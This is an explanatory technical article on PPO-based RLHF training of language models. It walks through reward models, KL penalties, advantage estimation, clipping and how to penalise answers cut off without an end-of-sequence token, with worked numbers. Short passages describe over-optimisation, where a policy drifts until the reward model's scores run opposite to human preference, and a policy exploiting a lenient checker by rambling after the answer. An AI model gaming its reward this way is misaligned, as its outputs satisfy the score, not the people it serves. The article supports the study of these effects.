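# Learning rate, end-of-sequence penalty and length bias in PPO training of language models

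## How does PPO train a language model, and what must be set by hand?

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that developers use to train language models on human or automated judgments of their answers. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score for how well it did, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored highly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied this idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), using human preferences to supply the score. The procedure is now called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the common account, which Lambert repeats in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ChatGPT's makers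 used a variant of PPO, and many early efforts elsewhere also built on PPO.

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and samples one. A special end-of-sequence (EOS) token marks the end of the answer. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the *policy*, and each token it samples is an *action*.

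Before a PPO run starts, a person must choose a dozen or so numbers. They include the learning rate, which scales every change to the model's weights, and the score for an answer that hits the length limit without an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. These choices affect whether training succeeds and how long the model's answers become.

### The three stages

PPO is the last of three training stages. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used these stages to train models that summarise Reddit posts. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended them to the mixed requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models, producing InstructGPT. The Reddit task has since become a standard test because summaries are short and their faults are easy to spot. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with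 PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) openly reproduced the Reddit work with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, and its published settings are a convenient example.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which trains a pretrained model to predict each next token in demonstrations of good answers. Huang and colleagues used 116,722 Reddit posts, each with the poster's own summary. The resulting model is called the *SFT model*.

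The second stage produces a *reward model*, which gives a whole answer one score. People see two answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer. (Formats vary: the InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.) The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model with a new output layer that returns a single number, and training minimises

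$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c) - r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)\big].$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the answer the person chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $r_\phi$ the score from a reward model with weights $\phi$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all comparisons. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the implied chance that a person would prefer it is 88%, and the loss is 0.13. The loss rises to 0.69 if the scores are equal, and to 2.13 if the rejected answer scores 2 points higher.

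This loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every score would not change it. To fix the zero point, all three summarisation and InstructGPT teams shifted the scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged 0. A fixed score of −1 for an unfinished answer is therefore one point below the average demonstration score. In Huang and colleagues' version, an answer's score is the reward model's output at the EOS token, the only position where the loss applied in training, so an answer without that token needs separate treatment.

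The third stage is PPO. The policy begins as a copy of the SFT model, and a second copy stays frozen as the *reference model*.

### One cycle of PPO

Training repeats the same cycle many times:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model scores each answer.
3. The program subtracts a charge for every token on which the policy has drifted from the reference model.
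4. A *value model* helps to estimate how much better or worse each token turned out than expected.
5. The optimiser takes several gradient steps on the same batch, adjusting both the policy and the value model.
6. The program discards the batch, and the updated policy writes new answers.

The charge in the third step is the *KL penalty*, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a whole answer the reward becomes

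$$R(x,y) = r_\phi(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy, with weights $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of drift. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the charge. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it holds the answers close to the kind of text on which the reward model learned its scores. They also showed what happens as the restraint loosens. Labellers at first preferred the summaries from more strongly optimised policies, then liked them less and less, until the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. This is *over-optimisation*.

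The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the logarithm of the ratio is a sum with one term per token. The program can therefore apply the KL penalty at each token. The reward model gives one score for the whole answer, which is added at the last token. *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision* (2024) writes the rewards in standard PPO as $[-KL_1, -KL_2, \ldots, R-KL_n]$, where $R$ is the reward model's score and the KL coefficient is omitted.

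Suppose an answer has five tokens, the last being the EOS token, with $\beta = 0.05$ and a reward-model score of 4.5. The log-ratios of policy to reference are 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.6 and 0.1. Each token's KL term is its log-ratio multiplied by −0.05. The first four tokens receive only this term, so their rewards are −0.020, −0.005, +0.010 and −0.030. The EOS token also receives the score, so its reward is 4.5 − 0.005 = 4.495. The third token's reward is positive because the reference model gave that token a higher probability than the policy did. A single token's KL penalty can therefore be negative, although the expected penalty never is. Huang and colleagues print the log of a real summary with the same pattern, a score of 4.50 at the EOS token and small KL terms everywhere else.

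### From rewards to advantages

A single reward of 4.5 points at the end does not show how much each of the five tokens contributed to it. PPO therefore estimates each token's *advantage*, which is how much better the token turned out than the policy's usual behaviour at that point. The estimate uses a value model (or *critic*), which predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. All three teams started the value model from the reward model's weights. Stiennon and colleagues also kept it entirely separate from the policy, so that early updates to the value model could not damage the policy.

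The usual recipe is *generalised advantage estimation* (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*:

$$\delta_t = R_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \sum_{l=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written before token $t$, $V(s_t)$ is the value model's prediction at that state, and $R_t$ is the reward for token $t$. The prediction error $\delta_t$ is that reward plus the prediction at the next state, minus the prediction at $s_t$. The advantage $\hat{A}_t$ is the sum of the prediction errors from token $t$ onwards, with the error $l$ tokens ahead multiplied by $(\gamma\lambda)^l$. Rewards and predictions are zero after the end of the answer. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 would make distant rewards worth less, but language-model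 training nearly always sets it to 1, so only $\lambda$ reduces the weight of later errors.

Suppose the value model predicts 3.0, 3.2, 3.1, 3.6 and 4.0 before the five tokens of the example. With $\gamma = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.95$, the advantages are as follows.

| Token | Reward $R_t$ | Prediction $V(s_t)$ | Surprise $\delta_t$ | Advantage $\hat{A}_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.020 | 3.0 | 0.180 | 1.26 |
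| 2 | −0.005 | 3.2 | −0.105 | 1.14 |
| 3 | +0.010 | 3.1 | 0.510 | 1.31 |
| 4 | −0.030 | 3.6 | 0.370 | 0.84 |
| 5 (EOS) | 4.495 | 4.0 | 0.495 | 0.50 |

The EOS token receives nearly all the reward but has the smallest advantage, because the value model had already predicted 4.0 points by then. The second token's own surprise is negative, but the positive surprises after it are large enough to make its advantage positive.

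At $\lambda = 0$, each advantage would equal the surprise in its own row, and any error in the value model would directly affect the policy's training. At $\lambda = 1$, the first token's advantage would be the whole reward minus the first prediction, 4.45 − 3.0 = 1.45. That estimate is correct on average even when the value model is wrong, but it is noisy because it depends on everything that happens later in the answer. Values in between trade value-model error against noise. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the first token's advantage includes 81% of the final surprise in a five-token answer but only about 7% in a 53-token answer, and this decay affects length.

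Many implementations then *whiten* the advantages by subtracting the batch mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean can change an advantage's sign. If the mean advantage in the batch were 0.9, the advantages of the fourth and fifth tokens in the example would become negative, and the update would make those tokens less likely. Huang and colleagues also describe an optional whitening of the rewards that adds the mean back afterwards, so that only the spread changes.

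### The clipped update

PPO now adjusts the policy to make tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative advantages less likely. The objective that it maximises is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

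The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy wrote the answer. The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range, and $\mathbb{E}_t$ is the average over tokens. Suppose the policy gave the EOS token a probability of 0.50 when it wrote the answer, and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. If the token's advantage is positive, raising its probability improves the objective only until the probability reaches 0.60. If the advantage is negative, lowering the probability improves the objective only until it reaches 0.40. If a gradient step has moved the probability in the wrong direction, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so clipping does not weaken the gradient that moves it back.

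Clipping removes the incentive to go further, but updates driven by other tokens can still move this one past 0.60 because all tokens share the same weights.

These formulas use two older versions of the policy. The clip uses $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that generated the current batch. The program refreshes it every cycle, so the clip restrains only the change within a single cycle. The KL penalty uses the reference model, which stays fixed, so it restrains the total change in the policy over the run.

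Schulman and colleagues tested the clip in PPO's original experiments, on seven simulated robotics tasks with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Without clipping or any other limit on policy updates, the average score was −0.39, worse than acting at random. With the clip range $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, it was 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70. The policies were tiny networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, so the ranking of the three values is weak evidence about language models, but 0.2 has remained a common choice.

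The first gradient step on a batch starts from a ratio of 1, so the clip can take effect only from the second step on. Huang and colleagues switch off dropout, the random silencing of units during training, partly because it would shift this starting ratio. Lambert notes that many language-model runs take just one step per batch, which leaves the KL penalty to restrain the policy. The Tülu 3 training recipe, however, used four passes per batch for models of 8 and 70 billion parameters, and one for the 405-billion model to keep training stable.

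### The settings

The table lists the main choices, with the values from Huang and colleagues.

| Setting | What it does | Example value |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | Scales each change to the weights | 3 × 10⁻⁶, linear schedule |
| Response cap | Limits the number of tokens in an answer | 53 tokens |
| Missing-EOS penalty | Sets the score of an answer cut off at the cap | −1 |
| KL coefficient β | Sets the price of drifting from the reference model | 0.05 |
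| GAE parameter λ | Sets how far a later surprise reaches back | 0.95 |
| Clip range ε | Sets where a change in a token's probability stops paying | 0.2 |
| Passes per batch | Sets how often the optimiser reuses the same answers | 4 |
| Batch size | Sets how many answers each cycle collects | 512 |
| Sampling temperature | Makes the policy's draws more varied (high) or more predictable (low) | 0.7 |

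Their run covered a million answers, or roughly 1,950 cycles. Each pass used the whole batch for a single gradient step, so the policy took about 7,800 steps. Minor settings include the weight of the value model's loss (0.1) and a separate clip on its predictions (0.2). The team used one learning rate for all three stages and did not search for a better one, whereas the original summarisation project had tuned each stage separately. The settings in the table worked on short summaries, but nobody has shown that they are the best ones even for that task.

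Other projects keep some of these values and change others a lot. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) also used a β of 0.05 and a temperature of 0.7, but allowed 1,024 tokens and gave truncated answers a score of −10.

β in particular has no meaning apart from the reward model. If one reward model's scores spread twice as widely as another's, the same β buys half as much restraint, and whitening the advantages does not correct this, because it rescales the score and the KL charge together. One would expect PPO to be touchy about the range of the scores for that reason. Ivison and colleagues found otherwise: their reward models differed greatly in output range and PPO coped well. They did lower β to 0.0325 for their largest reward models, of 70 billion parameters, and gave a different explanation, namely that a better reward model is harder to over-optimise and so needs less restraint.

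### Methods without a value model

Some of the evidence on answer length comes from two relatives of PPO, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) and group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which replace the value model with a comparison among several answers to the same prompt. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other answers from each answer's reward. If four answers have rewards of 4.5, 2, 1 and 0.5, the first has an advantage of 4.5 − 1.17 = 3.33. GRPO subtracts the average reward of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation. It keeps PPO's clip and usually places the KL penalty in the loss rather than in the reward. Lambert explains that both methods give every token in an answer, including the EOS token, the same advantage.

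## Why does an unfinished answer need a penalty?

PPO needs a score for every answer in the batch, including *truncated outputs*, which reach the response length limit without an end-of-sequence (EOS) token. A standard reward model can't score these answers meaningfully, so developers either give them a low fixed score or subtract a penalty from the reward model's score. This is called the *missing-EOS penalty*, or *EOS trick*.

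### Where the reward model's score is valid

A reward model outputs a number at every token of an answer, but its training loss applies only at the EOS token. The numbers at all other tokens therefore have no training target.

Huang and colleagues print the reward model's outputs for a Reddit summary written by one of their one-billion-parameter policies. The summary begins "Been with GF for" and ends "leave me alone?". The output is −7.04 at "for", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the EOS token that follows, and only this last value is a score.

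The reward model was never trained to judge an unfinished summary, so its scores before the EOS token shouldn't be read as a running measure of quality. Its training loss would have been the same if those scores had all been positive. Huang and colleagues found that almost all of them were negative, with every policy and reward model they examined.

A truncated answer would therefore often get a low score even without special treatment. Their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model gave −6.72 to an answer from an untuned model that repeated itself until it broke off at "You're in a". For the same post, it gave −1.66 to the poster's own summary and 2.87 to a PPO model's. But an answer that happens to be cut off at a lucky point can avoid a low score, and PPO would reinforce it too. If the cap had fallen right after the question mark in the first example, the score would have been within half a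 point of the finished summary's.

The value model starts from the reward model's weights, so at first it gives the same odd outputs partway through an answer. But PPO trains the value model at every token, so its mid-answer outputs become meaningful, unlike the reward model's.

### The procedure step by step

With Huang and colleagues' cap of 53 tokens, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The policy samples tokens up to the cap.
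2. The program finds the first EOS token and discards everything after it.
3. The program fills the empty positions with a padding token, so that all answers in the batch have the same length.
4. The reward model processes the prompt and the answer, and the program reads the number at the last token before the padding.
5. If the answer contains no EOS token, the program replaces that number with −1. Some libraries subtract a fixed amount instead.

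Suppose one answer has its EOS token at position 31. The program adds 22 padding tokens and reads the score at position 31. A second answer has its EOS token at position 53, so it needs no padding, and the score at that position is valid. A third answer has 53 tokens but no EOS token. The reward model still returns a score at position 53, but the program discards it and records −1.

Some programs let the policy keep sampling after the EOS token. This wastes computation but doesn't change the answer, because step 2 removes the extra tokens. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.rlhf.sequence_processing* contains a function for steps 2 and 3. Another training library, verl, sets the mask to zero for every token after the EOS token when it computes advantages.

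According to Huang and colleagues, the penalty guarantees a defined score for every answer and encourages the policy to finish within the cap. The reward model alone would not have kept answers within 53 tokens, because the comparisons it learnt from included summaries of up to 169 tokens.

Any constant would give truncated answers a defined score, but to discourage them, the constant must also be lower than the average score the policy could get by stopping.

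An alternative is to append an EOS token to each truncated answer and read the reward model's score there. The score would then come from the right position, but it would be reliable only if the reward model had learned from truncated answers. The larger drawback is that the policy would receive the score without producing an EOS token itself, so training would do little to teach it to stop.

### From full stops to EOS tokens

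The practice of penalising unfinished answers began without an EOS token. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019), the policy continued a story by exactly 24 tokens. The program cut the text at a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, or gave a fixed reward of −1 if there was none. For summaries of up to 75 tokens, it looked instead for a line break between tokens 55 and 75. The team called the full stop a crude approximation to the end of a sentence, and chose it because it was easy to build into training and made the labellers' task easier.

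This rule set both a minimum and a maximum length. A continuation whose only full stop came at token 10 received −1, just like one with no full stop. The labellers saw only samples that met the condition, so the fixed score applied to answers for which the reward model had no human judgments, as the penalty for a missing EOS token does today. In a 2023 post, *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang and colleagues worked through OpenAI's code and found that it cuts the text, runs the reward model, then overwrites the score where the stopping mark is missing. Later systems use the same order.

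The 2020 summarisation project switched to a real EOS token. According to *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, an episode ends when the policy outputs that token. It is less certain how OpenAI handled summaries without one during training. Huang and colleagues ran the released model and noticed that its summaries always ended with an EOS token and stayed under 48 tokens. They suspect that OpenAI achieved this by replacing the score of unfinished summaries with −1, as it did in 2019.

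That is an inference from the finished model's behaviour and the earlier code. It is plausible, but the supervised data would have had the same effect, because the 2020 team kept only posts whose human summaries had 24 to 48 tokens.

Huang and colleagues' two accounts of the 2020 code also conflict. According to the 2023 post, sampling stops at the EOS token and the program reads the score one position before it. According to the 2024 paper, sampling continues to a fixed length and the program reads the score at the EOS token. The later account is probably more reliable, because the team had by then reproduced the whole summarisation pipeline. Neither account makes clear what score a truncated summary received.

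### Replacing the score or subtracting from it

The PPO code in TRL, Hugging Face's widely used training library, follows Huang and colleagues' paper, but its penalty no longer works as theirs does. In a 2024 version, documented in *PPOv2 Trainer*, the program replaced the score of an answer without an EOS token with a fixed value. Hugging Face later renamed this trainer PPO, according to the release notes in *Major and breaking changes*. According to the current guide, *PPO Trainer*, the program now subtracts a fixed amount from such an answer's score. The amount must be positive, and the example commands use 1.0.

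The table compares the two rules on the "Been with GF" summary, as if the cap had cut it at one of four points. It uses the readings Huang and colleagues printed. The finished summary scored 0.65.

| Last token before the cut | Reward model's reading | Replaced with −1 | Lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "for" | −7.04 | −1 | −8.04 |
| "leave" | −4.63 | −1 | −5.63 |
| "alone" | −1.83 | −1 | −2.83 |
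| "?" | 0.24 | −1 | −0.76 |

Replacing the original scores with a fixed penalty gives all four answers the same score and discards the meaningless originals. It can also be lenient, since it raises the first answer's score from −7.04 to −1.

Subtracting a penalty keeps the reading, so the penalised score still consists mostly of a number that training never gave a meaning. Under subtraction, an answer cut after the question mark scores 7.28 points more than one cut after "for", and an EOS token adds only another 1.41. Under replacement, the place of the cut makes no difference and the EOS token adds 1.65. These figures come from a single summary, but the pattern should recur wherever the readings climb towards the end of an answer. In those cases, PPO with subtraction reinforces reaching the end of a sentence at the cap more than marking the answer as finished.

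Subtracting 1 does not guarantee a low score either. If the score at the length cap were 3, the truncated answer would still get 2 points.

Hugging Face's own test results cannot show which rule works better, because a different model judged each test. With replacement, a one-billion-parameter model's summaries won 52.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, against 34.4% for the SFT model. With subtraction, the figures were 64.7% and 33.0%, judged by GPT-4o mini.

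The change also makes it risky to reuse old settings. A value of −1 was the natural choice when the penalty replaced the score, but subtracting −1 would add a point to the score of every truncated answer, so the penalty must now be positive. In the current version, the penalty and the stop token at which the program cuts the answer are both off by default.

### The padding mistake

PPO reinforces what the policy samples, so learning to stop is much easier for a policy that already stops sometimes. Before PPO begins, a common mistake in supervised fine-tuning can remove the policy's ability to stop.

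Fine-tuning processes demonstrations in batches, padding the shorter ones to a common length and leaving the padding out of the loss. GPT-style models usually come without a padding token, because pretraining packs texts end to end and needs no padding. Many developers therefore use the EOS token as padding. If the program then leaves every EOS token out of the loss, it also leaves out the real one at the end of each demonstration.

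A summary of 30 tokens followed by an EOS token needs 22 padding tokens to reach a length of 53. If the EOS token is also used for padding, a program that masks every copy of it leaves 23 positions out of the loss, including the real end of the summary. The model learns to write the 30 tokens but isn't trained to stop after them. Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained this way often keeps writing without stopping, which could add to the tendency of RLHF models towards long answers. They use a separate padding token, and their final models reliably learnt to end their summaries. A program could also keep the shared token and mask by position, so that the first EOS token still counts towards the loss.

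A developer's blog post, Clay-Atlas' *mistral sft trainer cannot generate eos token* (2024), describes a fine-tuned model based on Mistral that failed to produce its end token in any test case. The developer found advice to check whether the training data contained the end token and to change the padding token. A missing end token and an unsuitable padding token would produce the same behaviour, so the symptom alone does not identify the cause.

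If fine-tuning leaves the EOS token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 at each position when PPO begins, about 0.5% of answers would finish within 53 tokens, or two or three in a batch of 512. If the penalty replaces the score, nearly all the others would receive the same −1. Once the value model had learnt to predict that score, the advantages would contain little information about how to write well or when to stop. TRL logs the number of EOS tokens that the policy generates, and a count near zero at the start of a run would be a sign of this problem.

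Using the same token for padding and EOS can also make the program read the score one token too early. Huang and colleagues' program finds the first padding token and reads the score one position before it. If EOS is also the padding token, the search stops at EOS, and the program reads the score at the token before it. In the "Been with GF" example, the score would be 0.24 instead of 0.65.

### When a judge or a checker gives the reward

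An earlier edition of Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer* lets the reward come from any function that returns a single value for a piece of text, not just a reward model. The function could be another language model acting as a judge, or a program that checks a mathematical answer. It can score a truncated answer like any other, so the penalty isn't needed to supply a defined score.

The penalty may still be needed for its effect on length. For example, a checker might search the text for a final answer and give 1 point if it is correct. If the cap cuts off the text before the answer appears, the checker gives 0, so the reward already discourages reaching the cap without answering. But if the policy states the correct answer early and then rambles until the cap, it still gets full credit. Only a penalty or a stricter checker would give it an incentive to stop after answering.

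An AI judge raises a similar problem, because it may give most of the credit to an answer that is good for nine-tenths of its length and then breaks off. Many programs also strip special tokens before they pass text to a judge, so the judge cannot distinguish a finished answer from one that happens to reach a full stop exactly at the cap. The training program can still penalise the unfinished answer by checking whether the policy produced an EOS token.

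The case for subtraction is stronger here than with a standard reward model, because a judge's score for an unfinished answer carries information. Subtracting a penalty preserves the difference between a good unfinished answer and a bad one, while replacing the score would erase it. This argument is based on how such rewards work, not on an experiment that compared the two rules. It also assumes that unfinished answers should count in training, though a developer could leave them out of the loss.

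## How large should the penalty be?

The penalty should make an unfinished answer score worse than a finished one, so the right size depends on the reward model's scores. If the penalty is too small, PPO can reinforce answers that run until they hit the response cap. If it is too large, a few truncated answers dominate training, and the policy learns little about writing well.

No published experiment appears to vary the penalty alone. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Direct Advantage Regression*, where they searched over penalties of 5, 10, 20 and 40 together with four learning rates. They reported only the best pair, so their result does not isolate the effect of the penalty. The case for any particular size therefore rests mostly on arithmetic and a few published scores.

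### The scale of the reward

The common value of −1 comes from OpenAI's 2019 project. According to the 2023 post by Huang and colleagues, OpenAI's code rescaled the reward model so that answers from the original language model had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1. A score of −1 was therefore one standard deviation below the mean. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 16% of answers would have scored lower.

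In their 2024 reproduction, Huang and colleagues kept the −1 and fixed the mean of the scores but not their spread. On a validation set of human comparisons, the scores had a standard deviation of 1.66 for the 1-billion-parameter reward model, 1.36 for the 2.8-billion model and 1.91 for the 6.9-billion model, so one point equaled between 0.52 and 0.73 standard deviations. The lowest scores in the set were six to eight points below the mean, which was more than four standard deviations for every model size. A fixed score would need to be about that low to rank below every finished answer.

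The same team published several answers to two Reddit posts, along with their scores from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. The table also shows how a penalty of 1 would change the scores of the unfinished answers, which came from a model without fine-tuning.

| Answer | Post about a crush | Post about a loud television |
|---|---|---|
| PPO model, finished | 2.87 | 1.33 |
| Poster's own summary | −1.66 | 1.34 |
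| SFT model, finished | −3.42 | −3.99 |
| Unfinished, score replaced with −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Unfinished, score lowered by 1 | −7.72 | −8.42 |

With replacement, the unfinished answers score 2.42 and 2.99 points higher than the SFT model's finished summaries. On the first post, the unfinished answer also scores higher than the poster's own summary. If the policy sampled such answers during training, PPO would make it less likely to finish. A fixed score of −5 would have put the unfinished answers last on both posts.

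This problem shrinks as the policy improves. Once finished answers score around 2.87, a truncated answer scoring −1 is nearly four points worse. The fixed score is weakest at the start of training, when finished answers are still poor. Huang and colleagues' policies learnt to stop anyway, probably because the SFT demonstrations all fitted within the cap and few early answers exceeded it.

The penalty is easier to choose when scores have known limits. If an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10, giving every unfinished answer a fixed score of −1 ranks it below any finished one. A penalty subtracted from the judge's score would have to exceed 9, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, to guarantee the same result. A developer may not want such a strict rule, since an excellent answer missing its last sentence can be more useful than a bad one that ends properly.

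### When stopping pays

A cautious choice is a penalty large enough that every unfinished answer scores below every finished one. A smaller penalty can be enough, depending on how much reward the policy could gain by writing more and how likely it is to hit the length cap.

Suppose the policy has reached a point where it could end its answer and score $s$. If it continues, it hits the cap with probability $q$ and scores $-c$. Otherwise it finishes with a better answer and scores $s+g$. The average score from continuing is $(1-q)(s+g)-qc$, so stopping is better when

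$$s > (1-q)(s+g) - qc, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad q(s+c) > (1-q)\,g.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the expected loss from hitting the cap, and the right side is the expected gain from a longer answer. With $s=1$, $g=0.5$ and $q=0.2$, the inequality becomes $0.2(1+c) > 0.4$, so the break-even value is $c=1$. At a fixed score of −1, stopping and continuing both earn 1 point on average, and at any lower score stopping earns more.

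If every score were ten times as large, the break-even value would be 10. If the reward model instead added 5 points to every finished answer, any fixed score below +4 would favour stopping.

If the program instead subtracts a penalty $p$ from the reward model's score at the cap, $u$, stopping is better when $q(s-u+p) > (1-q)g$. Adding 5 points to every score raises both $s$ and $u$ by 5, so the break-even penalty stays the same. Multiplying every score by ten still multiplies the break-even penalty by ten.

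The break-even penalty also depends on how an answer cut off at the length cap is scored. In the example, if a judge gives the unfinished answer 1.5 points, the break-even penalty is 2.5. If a reward model gives it −4, stopping is already the better option without any penalty.

The inequality can also be solved for the risk of truncation. Continuing pays only while $q$ is below $g/(s+g+c)$. For the same half-point gain, the limits are:

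| Fixed score for truncation | Highest risk at which continuing pays |
|---|---|
| −1 | 20% |
| −5 | 7.7% |
| −10 | 4.3% |
| −40 | 1.2% |

A very large penalty would therefore also shorten many answers that could have finished within the cap. At −40, a half-point improvement is worth pursuing only if the risk of truncation is below 1.2%.

PPO doesn't calculate these averages explicitly, but the inequality shows which way the rewards push the probability of the EOS token, provided that the value model is accurate and the KL penalties are small. In theory, even a narrow margin is enough, because the ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the answer's score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With $\beta = 0.05$, a one-point lead over another answer multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by $e^{20}$, or about 485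 million. Real runs end long before they reach that ideal, so an EOS penalty well above break-even mainly affects how strongly each update pushes the policy to stop.

### The cost of a very large penalty

Whitening makes that extra push expensive, because a few very low scores can greatly increase the spread by which it divides the advantages.

For a simple illustration, treat each answer as a single number. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers is truncated and scores $-c$, while finished answers have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The variance of the whole batch is

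$$(1-p) + p(1-p)(1+c)^2.$$

The first term comes from differences among finished answers, and the second from the gap between finished and truncated ones. After whitening, the spread of the finished answers is 1 divided by the square root of this variance.

| Share truncated | Fixed score | Spread of finished answers | Whitened value of a finished answer that scored 0 | Whitened value of a truncated answer |
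|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.89 | −0.71 | −1.60 |
| 10% | −10 | 0.29 | +0.03 | −2.88 |
| 10% | −40 | 0.08 | +0.25 | −2.99 |
| 1% | −40 | 0.24 | −0.14 | −9.67 |

When 10% of answers are truncated, lowering their fixed score from −10 to −40 barely changes their whitened value, which cannot fall below −3. But the change removes more than two-thirds of the remaining spread among finished answers. The larger penalty therefore adds almost no pressure to stop and makes good and bad finished answers harder to tell apart.

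A large penalty can also reward bad writing. A finished answer that scored 0 is one standard deviation below the average for finished answers. If unfinished answers get a fixed score of −1, this answer's whitened value is negative, so PPO makes it less likely. If they get −40, the batch mean falls to −3.1 and the same answer's value is positive. Nearly every finished answer then has a positive value, so PPO reinforces finishing almost regardless of quality.

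Reducing truncation to 1% helps, but the spread is still 0.24, less than a quarter of the original. Truncated answers also get much larger negative values when they are rare than when they are common, so the few that occur can strongly affect an update.

PPO's actual calculation differs because it subtracts the value model's predictions and then whitens the advantages of individual tokens. If those predictions already account for likely truncation near the cap, the last tokens have less extreme advantages. But each truncated answer contributes more tokens than a finished one. If 10% of summaries are truncated at a cap of 53 tokens and the rest average 30, the truncated ones contribute 16% of the batch's tokens.

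NVIDIA's *An In-Depth Walkthrough of ProRLv2 in NeMo RL* describes a training recipe that has no value model and combines a penalty for truncation with whitening across all valid tokens. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage in this recipe, so the simple calculation applies more directly. With the 16% share and a fixed score of −10, the spread among finished answers would be 0.24 instead of 0.29.

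GRPO has a similar problem within each small group of answers. Suppose four finished answers score 2, 1, 1 and 0. The worst has an advantage of −1.41. If one of the middle answers is truncated instead and scores −10, the worst finished answer's advantage becomes +0.36, so GRPO makes that same answer more likely.

*DLER* (2025), which studies how to shorten the answers of reasoning models, reports a case of truncation distorting advantages. A seven-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems with truncation as the length penalty. Truncation greatly increased the variance of the rewards, and accuracy under GRPO fell as answers became shorter. With rewards normalised across the whole batch instead of within each group, answers still became shorter but accuracy remained stable. This supports the concern about variance, but the experiment didn't test different penalty sizes or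 PPO with a value model.

A large penalty also magnifies unfair scores. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a system for training reasoning models, warns that a punitive score can penalize sound reasoning just because it is long.

### The response cap, reward clipping and the value model

The response cap determines the risk $q$, so a penalty that works with one cap may not suit another. Raising the cap makes truncation less likely at any given point and weakens the incentive to stop there. Lowering it does the opposite and also increases the number of truncated answers that enter whitening. He and colleagues searched for their settings on a task with a cap of 256 tokens, but their summarisation task had a cap of 64.

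Truncation can be very common when the cap is tight. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that around 40% of answers were truncated at first in a run with a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model and a cap of about 8,000 tokens. At that rate, a fixed score of −10 in the whitening example would leave a spread of only 0.18 among finished answers. A longer cap or better supervised fine-tuning would reduce truncation without narrowing that spread.

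Reward clipping, which forces every score into a fixed range, can make the size of the penalty irrelevant. Suppose the range is −5 to 5 and the program clips after replacing a truncated answer's score with a fixed one. Fixed scores of −10, −20 and −40 all become −5. A finished answer that scored −6 also becomes −5, the same score as a truncated one. If the program clips before applying the penalty, the penalty keeps its full size, and subtracting more than 10 guarantees that every truncated answer scores below every finished one.

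The value model must also learn to predict the penalised scores. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction and the reward that follows, so extreme scores have a large influence. If it predicts 1 for every answer in the batch with 10% truncation, truncated answers account for 31% of its loss with a fixed score of −1, 93% with −10 and 99.5% with −40. At the two larger penalties, little of the loss depends on distinguishing good finished answers from bad ones.

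This is riskier if the policy and the value model share weights, as they did in the PPO runs of He and colleagues, who suggested a separate value model as a possible improvement. Long answers may increase the risk, because the average effect of value errors on PPO's loss grows in proportion to answer length, according to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

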